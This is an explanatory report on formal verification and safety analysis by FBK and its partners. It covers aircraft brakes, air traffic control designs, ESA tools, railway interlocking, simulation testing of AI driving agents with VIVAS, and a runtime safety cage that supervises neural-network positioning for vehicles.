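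Arch1 reverses the order, although it is the simplest design. Bozzano and colleagues suspect that some of its contracts are too strong or their refinements too weak, but left the question to future work. The way contracts are written strongly affects the running time. On Arch2, the extra requirement about the two circuits raised the time for the refinement check from 102 to 583 seconds, and an early version with one huge contract for all eight wheels was slower than a separate contract for each wheel. These times exclude the work of writing the contracts.

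### What the probabilities mean

For the fault trees, the team combined five architectures, 15 undesired events, seven selections of faults and six limits on the size of the cut sets (one to five faults, or no limit). That made 3,150 runs, of which 3,089 finished and 61 timed out, usually after ten hours.

AIR6110 requires loss of all wheel braking to be "extremely remote", which means a probability of about 10⁻⁷ or less per flight hour. For Arch4, xSAP reported 4.51 × 10⁻¹⁰. It found no single fault that causes this event, six pairs, 627 sets of three and 629 sets of four, and then timed out on sets of five. Nearly all of the probability comes from the six pairs, and a reader can check it by hand:

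```
both pedal sensors fail:                 10⁻⁵ × 10⁻⁵                = 1.0 × 10⁻¹⁰
selector valve stuck, no green pressure: 10⁻⁵ × (3 × 10⁻⁵ + 5 × 10⁻⁶) = 3.5 × 10⁻¹⁰
```

The pedal sensors matter because their failure leaves the green pressure intact, so the selector valve does not switch to the blue circuit, where the pedals would still work.

The full computation timed out, so 4.51 × 10⁻¹⁰ is only a lower bound and can't by itself show that the brake stays under 10⁻⁷. A lower bound may say little about the true probability. For inadvertent braking with all wheels locked, xSAP found no cut sets of up to five faults and calculated a probability of 0. When the team analysed Arch2 with a smaller selection of faults, they found tens of thousands of cut sets, the smallest containing six faults.

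A lower bound can, however, show that a design fails. In Arch1, a fault in any of 17 parts of the control unit can cause loss of all braking, because a faulty unit may keep sending anti-skid commands that release the brakes. The lower bound is 1.45 × 10⁻⁴, more than a thousand times the limit, and further cut sets could only raise it.

To show that a design passes, the engineer needs an upper bound, such as the one the search by size gave for a variant of this brake. Even then, the result depends on the failure rates. Boeing supplied some, and the team estimated others from AIR6110. For the control unit, the team took the document's overall failure probability of 2.17 × 10⁻⁴, subtracted a small share for the monitor, and divided the rest equally among the other 24 parts. The analysis also assumes that the aircraft's electrical and hydraulic supplies never fail.

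The figures are more useful for comparing designs. Moving from Arch3 to Arch4 cuts the number of three-fault sets that cause loss of all braking from 1,252 to 627, but the probability stays at 4.51 × 10⁻¹⁰ because the six two-fault sets are unchanged. Inadvertent braking of one wheel is less likely in Arch1 (9.63 × 10⁻⁵) than in the redundant designs (1.20 × 10⁻⁴), because their blue circuit gives each wheel a second piston that can jam in the braking position. Both probabilities are far above the limit of 10⁻⁹, but the requirement covers only undetected braking, and the model cannot represent detection.

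Arch2 and Arch3 have identical fault trees, which suggests that putting both control channels in one box does not reduce safety. This holds only if the channels fail independently. A fire or a leak could more easily reach both channels in one box than in two separate units, and the study left such common causes of failure to future work.

The brake study used a textbook example, and Boeing did not use it to certify an aircraft. According to FBK, Boeing funded the wider collaboration to find out whether such methods could improve its design process and support certification. In a second case study, the partners examined an aircraft power supply called the Triple Modular Generator, and they published a paper on it in 2021. Cimatti and colleagues still listed Boeing among the centre's aerospace partners in 2025.

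### NASA's designs for air traffic control

NASA's engineers wanted to compare designs that existed only as outlines. Human controllers can keep track of only a limited number of aircraft, so NASA was considering systems in which software on the ground or on board keeps aircraft apart. In *Comparing Different Functional Allocations in Automated Air Traffic Control Design* (2015), Mattarei, Cimatti and colleagues examined how the division of that work affects safety. The event to avoid is loss of separation, when two aircraft come within 1,000 feet vertically and five nautical miles horizontally of each other.

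The model records only whether the intended routes of two aircraft conflict in each of four time windows: current (the next 30 seconds), near, mid and far. It contains no flight paths. Some aircraft separate themselves from others and ask the ground for help when they can't resolve a conflict, while the rest rely on ground control throughout. At most four aircraft take part in a conflict, which the researchers consider realistic because conflicts between more than two are very rare. They assumed that each piece of software works correctly and studied only how the parts interact.

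They wrote 93 LTL properties and checked each against every design with nuXmv. In one design, two self-separating aircraft share the airspace with two ground-controlled ones, and neither kind transmits its plans for the far window. The self-separating aircraft can't detect distant conflicts with the ground-controlled ones, and ground control doesn't step in because nobody has asked it to. When both kinds transmit their far plans, nuXmv proves that no predicted conflict remains in that window.

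xSAP then counted the minimal cut sets for loss of separation in the same mix of aircraft, with and without broadcasts of far plans by the ground-controlled aircraft:

| Faults in the set | Without far plans | With far plans |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 5 |
| 2 | 16 | 12 |
| 3 | 23 | 35 |

The larger number in the last row is no cause for alarm, because broadcasting far plans replaces one set of two faults with three sets of three and one of four. Without far plans, a ground-controlled and a self-separating aircraft can lose separation when both lose contact with the ground. With far plans, the self-separating aircraft can still react, so a third fault is needed, or in one case a third and a fourth. Broadcasting far plans does not remove the five single faults.

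NASA had no failure rates for unbuilt components, so the team compared the probability formulas that xSAP exports. These formulas show the failure rates at which the ranking of two designs changes.

An early version of the model missed a known violation because it allowed only one exchange of messages between manoeuvres. The violation needs several exchanges, and an earlier study, which shares an author with this one, had already found it. Mattarei and colleagues therefore changed the model. They describe the project as a study of the conceptual phase that helped NASA direct its research groups. It did not approve a design for use.

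### Tools for the European Space Agency

FBK helped to build design tools for the European Space Agency (ESA) that engineers could apply to their own spacecraft. A series of ESA studies between 2008 and 2016 produced COMPASS, according to FBK's *Projects*. Engineers describe hardware and software together in a dialect of AADL, a standard language for system architecture, and COMPASS applies verification and safety analysis to that description. The stated motivation was fatal defects like those that affected the control systems of the Ariane 5 rocket and Mars Pathfinder.

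Later studies extended COMPASS separately. AUTOGEF generated software for detecting faults and recovering from them, FAME developed a process for designing such software, and HASDEL, which Airbus coordinated, dealt with launch rockets. The versions became incompatible, so another project merged selected features into COMPASS 3.0. COMPASTA connects COMPASS with TASTE, ESA's environment for developing embedded software. TASTE generates software from the models, so the connection brings the analysis closer to the code.

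FBK's *Publications* lists papers on COMPASTA from 2022 and 2023, and a 2017 case study that applied timed failure propagation to ESA's Solar Orbiter spacecraft. These are research tools and case studies, and FBK does not name any mission that depended on them for approval.

### European train control requirements

A design can satisfy its requirements and still be unsafe if the requirements are wrong. The European Train Control System (ETCS) allows trains to cross national borders under one signalling system, so manufacturers have to interpret its specification the same way. The European Railway Agency commissioned EuRailCheck to develop a method and tools for translating the ETCS specification into logic and validating it.

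This kind of check doesn't require a design. Suppose one requirement is that a train must brake whenever it loses radio contact, and another is that it must hold its speed inside a tunnel. A solver can search for a run in which a train loses contact in a tunnel and both requirements hold. If there is none, the requirements conflict. The solver can't determine which one the railway intended, so experts still have to decide. EuRailCheck was a project to develop and try out a method, and it did not put a train control system into service.

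### Interlocking for the Italian railways

FBK's work with Rete Ferroviaria Italiana (RFI), which runs the Italian rail network, is closer to daily use. An interlocking is the system that prevents conflicting train movements at a station or junction. Before it clears a signal, it checks that the route is free, locks the points in position and blocks every conflicting route. Many interlockings are still built from electromechanical relays. In *A formal approach to railways interlocking design*, Cimatti (2024) describes these relay systems as hard to understand and costly to modify.

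RFI also wants to avoid depending on its suppliers. If each supplier interprets the rules in its own way, RFI gradually loses its knowledge of its own systems. *A Model-Based Approach to the Design, Verification and Deployment of Railway Interlocking* (Amendola, Becchi and colleagues, 2020) describes a remedy. Railway experts write the logic in a restricted form of natural language, such as "verify that the timer TOWait is expired". The AIDA tool translates the text into diagrams and then into code, in Python for simulation and in C for the station's computer. Nobody may edit the generated code by hand, so every line traces back to a requirement.

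The logic is generic. It defines types such as a signal, a set of points or a route, and each station then has its own configuration of them. Amendola and colleagues distinguish three levels of verification:

- **Structure.** Quick checks on each type find states that the logic can never reach or never leave, and transitions that conflict.
- **One station.** A translator turns the C code and the station's configuration into a transition system for nuXmv. Any counterexample can run in the simulator, where railway experts can watch it. Even the smallest stations contain hundreds of objects and medium-sized ones contain thousands, which can be too many for the model checker. A proof for one station also says nothing about the next.
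- **All stations.** A proof of the generic logic would cover every configuration. In 2020 this was well beyond existing automatic methods, which handled two to four types of process, while the interlocking has dozens.

By 2025, FBK had such a proof for one system. Cavada, Cimatti and colleagues proved the required properties of a railway protection system for all possible configurations (*Automated Parameterized Verification of a Railway Protection System with Dafny*, 2025). They used Dafny, a programming language with a built-in prover. Dafny normally needs a person to write down what each routine assumes and guarantees, but here AIDA generated most of this automatically. The proof covers the logic as translated into Dafny. The C code comes from a separate translation, so it could still contain errors.

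A component that controls signal colours was harder to verify. *Formal Analysis of a Railway Signaling Block Designed in AIDA* (Cavada, Cimatti and colleagues, 2025) reports that Dafny failed to prove the component's properties. The team inspected the failures by hand and found corner cases that were actual bugs. After they corrected the logic, Dafny still could not complete the proof, which could have meant either that the logic was still wrong or that the prover was too weak. The team therefore built a smaller model that kept the most relevant parts and let the others behave arbitrarily. nuXmv could analyse this model completely and found further violations, each with a counterexample showing how it happens.

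The team also uses testing to cover what the proofs do not. Experts write generic test cases, and a tool called TOSCA adapts them to each station. AIDA runs them on the generated code, which is connected to a simulator of trains and station equipment. The tests can therefore exercise a whole large station, but only in situations that a person or the test generator has chosen. According to FBK's *ACC Projects*, formal verification complements this testing, but the team has not yet scaled the verification up to large systems.

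That is one aim of the current phase, ACC3-OPERA, which began in December 2025 and runs until June 2028. The phase will also turn the tools into an integrated industrial product. Besides AIDA and TOSCA, the tools include CARMEN for formal proofs, LUCIA for converting regulations into precise rules, and NORMA for old relay circuits. NORMA derives properties and test cases from a circuit diagram, so engineers can check whether new software behaves like the relays it replaces. The projects have had a total budget of about €2.8 million since 2017.

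FBK reports that railway experts already use the tools to design, verify and deploy several operational systems. The interlocking work is the only project in this group with reported operational use. FBK doesn't name the stations or say which of their properties have been proved, so its report is stronger evidence that experts use the tools regularly than that any working station has been fully proved correct.

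## How does the group check systems that contain AI components?

Railway experts write down the rules an interlocking follows, so a tool can check the software against them. Nobody writes such rules for a neural network that recognises cars in camera images. A training program adjusts millions of numbers until the network does well on a set of examples, and an engineer can't tell from those numbers what the network will do on a foggy night.

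In two projects for ESA, FBK worked on how to check systems that contain AI components. VIVAS tests a whole system in simulation, including its AI components. VAIPOSA adds a supervisor that checks the output of an AI component while the system runs. FBK did not try to prove properties of a neural network in either project.

### Proving the network or testing the system

Such proofs are possible because a trained network is a fixed calculation, which a tool can translate into a formula. A solver then searches for an input that produces a bad output. If it shows that there is none, the property holds for every input in the chosen range. Reluplex, a tool that Guy Katz and colleagues published in 2017, did this for experimental networks that advise drones how to avoid other aircraft. Each network takes only five numbers, such as the distance and speed of the other aircraft, so engineers can write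 down what it should advise in a given situation.

The property is much harder to write for camera images. *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (2026) points out that most verification techniques need a specification of what counts as correct. Nobody has a formula over pixels that separates images with a car from images without one. Researchers often prove a substitute property, for instance that small changes in brightness don't alter the network's answer for one photograph, but that proof doesn't cover other photographs.

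A proof about the network would also leave out the rest of the vehicle. A car with perfect image recognition can still crash if its controller brakes too late. Simulating the whole system tests whether the AI model works with the other components and handles the disturbances they cause. Solenix's *VIVAS Executive Summary Report* (2023) gives this reason for system-level testing and presents it as a complement to validating the model during training.

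The drawback, as with any testing, is that the results depend heavily on which situations the testers choose. FBK uses its model checker to choose them systematically.

### How VIVAS turns a counterexample into a test

Solenix, FBK and Trasys developed VIVAS in 2022 and 2023 and tried it on a simulated Mars rover. One of the rover's AI models estimated how much time and energy its activities would need, and another looked for unusual objects in its images. FBK later applied the method to self-driving cars. In *System-level simulation-based verification of Autonomous Driving Systems with the VIVAS framework*, Goyal, Griggio and Tonetta used it to test four AI drivers in CARLA, an open-source driving simulator.

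The process starts with a small nuXmv model of three cars on a three-lane motorway. Each step lasts one second. The car under test stays in the middle lane and drives at 5 metres per second. If it would otherwise hit a car ahead, it brakes as hard as it can. The other two cars may accelerate, brake and change lanes freely within physical limits, but the model excludes all collisions.

The team described traffic situations using a three-by-three grid of cells around the test car. Each of the two other cars can be in any of the eight outer cells. The position of the front cells depends on the test car's braking distance. At 5 metres per second, the test car needs 2.7 metres to stop, and the front-left cell runs from 9.7 to 23.7 metres ahead. A scenario consists of an initial and a later arrangement of the two other cars. That gives 8⁴ = 4,096 scenarios, from which the team selected 144, partly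 by leaving out symmetrical ones.

For each scenario, VIVAS gives nuXmv the claim that it can never occur. One of the 144 claims, with the cell numbers replaced by words, is:

```
!F (car1 = front_left & car2 = right &
    X F (car1 = front & car2 = front))
```

nuXmv then searches for a counterexample with bounded model checking. Any counterexample is a run in which the scenario does occur, with a speed and a lane for every car at every second, so it can serve as the plan for a test. In this case, the first car moves ahead in the left lane while the second stays alongside on the right, and later both are in front of the test car in its own lane. nuXmv found plans for 142 of the scenarios within 1,000 seconds each and for the other two within 1,300 seconds.

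A plan omits many details that the simulator needs, so VIVAS fills them in and produces several concrete versions of each scenario. The driving study used 12 versions, which combined four kinds of weather with three starting positions for the other cars (4 metres behind the test car, level with it, or 4 metres ahead). The other cars follow the plan, but the AI driver controls the test car using the simulated cameras. Three of the four AI drivers also use a laser scanner.

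After each run, a runtime monitor checks whether the planned scenario happened and whether the required property held. This gives four possible verdicts:

| | Property held | Property violated |
|---|---|---|
| **Scenario happened** | The test is relevant and passes | The test is relevant and fails |
| **Scenario did not happen** | Good behaviour in an unplanned situation | Failure in an unplanned situation |

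The nuXmv model of the test car is crude. It gives the car exact information about the position and distance of every other car, which no AI driver has. In an ordinary proof this would be a serious flaw, because the proof applies to the real car only if the model includes everything the real car might do. Goyal and colleagues consider that extremely hard to ensure for components that rely on machine learning.

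VIVAS avoids the problem because its monitor doesn't use the model of the AI. FBK's software generates the monitor from the property and the model of the surroundings, and the monitor reads the simulator's records of positions, lanes and collision-sensor signals, among other data. If the AI driver does something the model excludes, like swerving into another lane, the planned scenario may not happen. The monitor reports that, and it still detects any collision. A poor model of the AI therefore wastes tests, but it can't make a failed test count as a pass. The verdict does depend on the simulator, which VIVAS assumes is accurate.

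### Four AI drivers on a simulated motorway

The 144 scenarios in 12 versions each came to 1,728 simulations per driver. At five to ten minutes per simulation, that is 6 to 12 days of computing. All four drivers had ranked among the top six on CARLA's public leaderboard. Each had to travel 200 metres along its lane without driving into another car:

| Driver | Front collisions | Goal not reached | Runs that reproduced the scenario | Scenarios reproduced at least once (of 144) |
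|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interfuser | 253 | 229 | 816 | 90 |
| TCP | 19 | 1,020 | 235 | 64 |
| TF++ | 228 | 230 | 610 | 86 |
| LAV | 222 | 743 | 231 | 35 |

TCP had by far the fewest collisions because it stopped whenever another car came up in the next lane, but it failed to reach its goal in 59% of the runs. A car that never moves satisfies the requirement never to crash, so the team also needed the second property, F (goal).

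When Interfuser was tested against the no-collision property, the planned scenario happened in 816 runs, with 81 collisions, and did not happen in 912, with 172 collisions. In one of the 81, at night in heavy rain, one car moved in from the left and a second cut in from the right just after. Interfuser detected the first car correctly but kept accelerating, and it braked only after the second car had hit it. Interfuser passed the same test in the other three kinds of weather.

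How closely the other cars cut in usually mattered more than the weather. Of TF++'s 228 collisions, 195 happened when the other cars started 4 metres behind and so cut in at a shorter distance. Interfuser crashed 69 times at clear noon, which should be the easiest condition, and 62 times in night rain. But weather in CARLA only changes the camera images. Roads don't become slippery and the laser scanner is unaffected, so the study can't show how the drivers would handle real rain. The drivers also never exceeded 5 metres per second (18 km/h), far below normal motorway speed.

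Between 54 and 109 of the 144 scenarios never happened in the simulator, depending on the driver, partly because of how the AI drivers behaved. Their speed varied by up to 1 metre per second around the planned value, so the other cars arrived too early or too late to be in the right cell. LAV also often changed lanes at random at the start. The other cars couldn't adapt, because CARLA's scenario tool has no instruction such as "drive until you are 10 metres ahead of the test car".

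The second cause was a difference in vehicle physics between the nuXmv model and CARLA. The model limits acceleration to 5.6 m/s² and braking to 4.6 m/s², estimates the team took from the literature, but some cars in CARLA accelerate at 12 m/s² and brake at 15 m/s². As a result, some of the other cars hit each other during lane changes, which the plan had ruled out.

This makes the choice of scenarios less systematic than the 144 plans suggest. Even for Interfuser, more than a third of the situations the team wanted to test went untested. The collisions are still useful to a developer because each comes with a recording.

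### Monitoring with NuRV

The monitor in the driving study uses NuRV, an extension of nuXmv that checks a system's actual behaviour against LTL properties. According to FBK's *NuRV* page, it can check recordings or a running system, and it can generate a monitor as a separate program in languages such as C, Java and Python. A monitor needs far less computation than a model checker because it follows one run instead of all possible runs.

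The monitor also has access only to the run so far. For the property F (goal), it can report success as soon as the car arrives, but before that it can't determine whether the car will arrive. NuRV therefore has a "not yet decided" verdict in addition to true and false. FBK (2021) describes a fourth verdict for runs that contradict the model supplied with the property.

That model is optional, but it can let NuRV reach a verdict earlier. Suppose a rover must never run out of power. An ordinary monitor raises the alarm when the battery is empty. If NuRV has a model in which a broken charger never recovers and the battery then always drains, it can report the violation when the charger breaks. In an abstract for the TIME 2026 conference, Cimatti relates this to the kind of fault analysis that xSAP does. That analysis takes place at the design stage, whereas a monitor with a model works on a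 running system that it can only partly observe. Cimatti calls the remaining gap between such monitors and full fault diagnosis an open challenge.

### A safety cage for satellite and camera positioning

Live monitoring lets engineers use an AI component without trusting it completely. A safety cage checks the component's output and limits or blocks any that looks unreliable. The idea is well established, and the *Machine Learning Handbook* (2024) from ECSS, the European space standards body, includes a generic design.

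FBK built a safety cage for vehicle positioning in the VAIPOSA project, with GMV's British branch as its subcontractor. The project began in September 2024, according to ESA's *Verifiable AI/ML techniques for PNT applications*, and the partners presented the results in June 2026. Satellite positioning is accurate under an open sky but degrades between tall buildings and fails in tunnels, so VAIPOSA also works out the car's movement from two forward-facing cameras.

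The camera system uses one neural network to pick out recognisable points in each image and a second to match the points between images. It then uses conventional geometry to calculate how far the car has moved and turned. The system gives five updates per second, compared with one from the satellites, but each update only measures movement from the previous position, so small errors add up over time.

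The team tested the networks separately on five sets of 865 simulated images. Nobody had marked the correct points in these images, so the team checked properties that must hold regardless. For example, a point that appears in both the left and right images must be at the same height in each. ESA's *Final Presentation* reports that 85% of the matches met this condition within one pixel. When the team compared images of the same place in different light and weather, 60% of the matches were within three pixels. These are test results, not proofs, and the rest of the system must still handle many bad matches.

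Gomez, Griggio and colleagues, in *A Safety Cage for Reliable GNSS and AI-based PNT*, describe two layers of checks. The first consists of strict rules in LTL with time limits, which NuRV monitors. The rule for the satellite source is:

```
G[0,3] (hpl < th)
```

The satellite receiver's software supplies the variable hpl, the horizontal protection level. This is the radius of a circle around the estimated position that should contain the true position, with a risk of 2 × 10⁻⁹ that it doesn't. The threshold th depends on the width of the road. If the radius does not stay below the threshold throughout a three-second window, the cage blocks the satellite source. Other rules block the camera source when an image freezes or a camera stops responding, or switch to a different neural network when the images are too dark. If both sources fail, the cage sends a critical alarm to the vehicle's controller.

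Even short rules like these are easy to get wrong. Gomez and colleagues say the frozen-image rule forbids a camera from staying frozen for two seconds. But their formula, G[0,2] ¬frozen_image, is stricter because it forbids any frozen image in that period. The rule they describe would be F[0,2] ¬frozen_image.

If a source passes the strict rules, the second layer gives it a weight between 0 and 1. The weight comes from a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that falls smoothly from 1 to 0 as a warning sign gets worse:

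```
weight = 1 / (1 + e^(−k(x − c)))
```

For the satellites, x is minus the current protection level divided by its average over the last 20 steps, and c is −1.5. If the average protection level is 2 metres and the current level jumps to 3, the weight falls to 0.5. At 4.3 metres, the weight is close to 0. The camera source gets three such weights, based on the number of points found, the time needed to find them and the estimated uncertainty of the movement. The cage uses the lowest of the three.

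Because these weights depend on recent averages, they react to sudden changes. If the protection level rises slowly, the average rises with it and the weight barely falls. The problem then goes undetected until the radius exceeds the threshold and triggers the strict rule.

Finally, an extended Kalman filter combines the two sources. This standard method predicts the car's next position from its current motion and corrects the prediction with each new measurement, giving more weight to measurements expected to be more accurate. The satellite data keeps the estimate from drifting, and the cameras track the car's movement between satellite updates.

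### What the safety cage achieved

VIVAS generated 360 simulated drives with different maps, weather, routes and places on Earth. Each included one fault, which either reduced the number of visible satellites or made one or both cameras show a black or frozen image. The team compared the safety cage with each source alone and with a version that combined both sources using fixed weights. All errors are in metres:

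| Measure | Safety cage | Satellite only | Visual only | Fixed weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Root-mean-square position error, median drive | 4.86 | 20.14 | 16.24 | 6.10 |
| Root-mean-square position error, worst drive | 83.77 | 3,139.90 | 1,094.30 | 660.28 |
| Median position error, worst drive | 74.95 | 291.17 | 912.08 | 22.91 |
| Root-mean-square step error, median drive | 0.89 | 5.40 | 0.42 | 1.36 |
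| Root-mean-square step error, worst drive | 30.18 | 492.14 | 16.89 | 205.63 |

On a typical drive, most of the improvement comes from having two sources. Fixed weights reduce the error to 6.10 metres, and the cage cuts it by another fifth. The cage helps much more on bad drives, where a fixed weight keeps including a faulty source in the estimate. The mean error across all drives was 8.51 metres with the cage and 23.39 metres with fixed weights.

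The cage did best on 11 of the 16 statistics that Gomez and colleagues report. However, its highest median position error on any drive was 74.95 metres, compared with 22.91 metres for fixed weights. The cameras alone did better on four measures of step error, which compares the estimated movement between successive positions with the true movement. The filter pulls the estimate back towards the satellite position, which reduces the overall error but can make the estimated path jump. This is a drawback because steering needs a smooth path.

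The results probably overstate somewhat how well the cage works. The team tuned the cage's thresholds, time windows and curves by trial and error on a subset of the test scenarios, and did not report results for the remaining scenarios separately. The injected faults also resemble those the rules look for. None of them makes a neural network match the wrong points with high confidence, although difficult scenes may have caused such errors without any injected fault. The satellite faults only remove satellites, so the tests don't include a forged signal that gives a wrong position and a reassuringly small protection level.

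According to ESA's presentation, the alarms caught most large errors, but false alarms were frequent. All the tests took place in simulation. The presentation rates the system at technology readiness level 4, which means validation in a laboratory. Plans for the next stages include testing with real hardware and recorded data, reducing false alarms and adding a motion sensor.

According to FBK, VAIPOSA showed that AI can be part of a safety-critical navigation system if a verifiable supervisor governs it. The simulations support a narrower claim, that the supervisor prevents many of the largest errors. The combined estimate is usually more accurate than the satellite position, but it does not yet come with a protection level, which is a stated limit on how wrong a position might be. The satellite receiver does supply one with its position.
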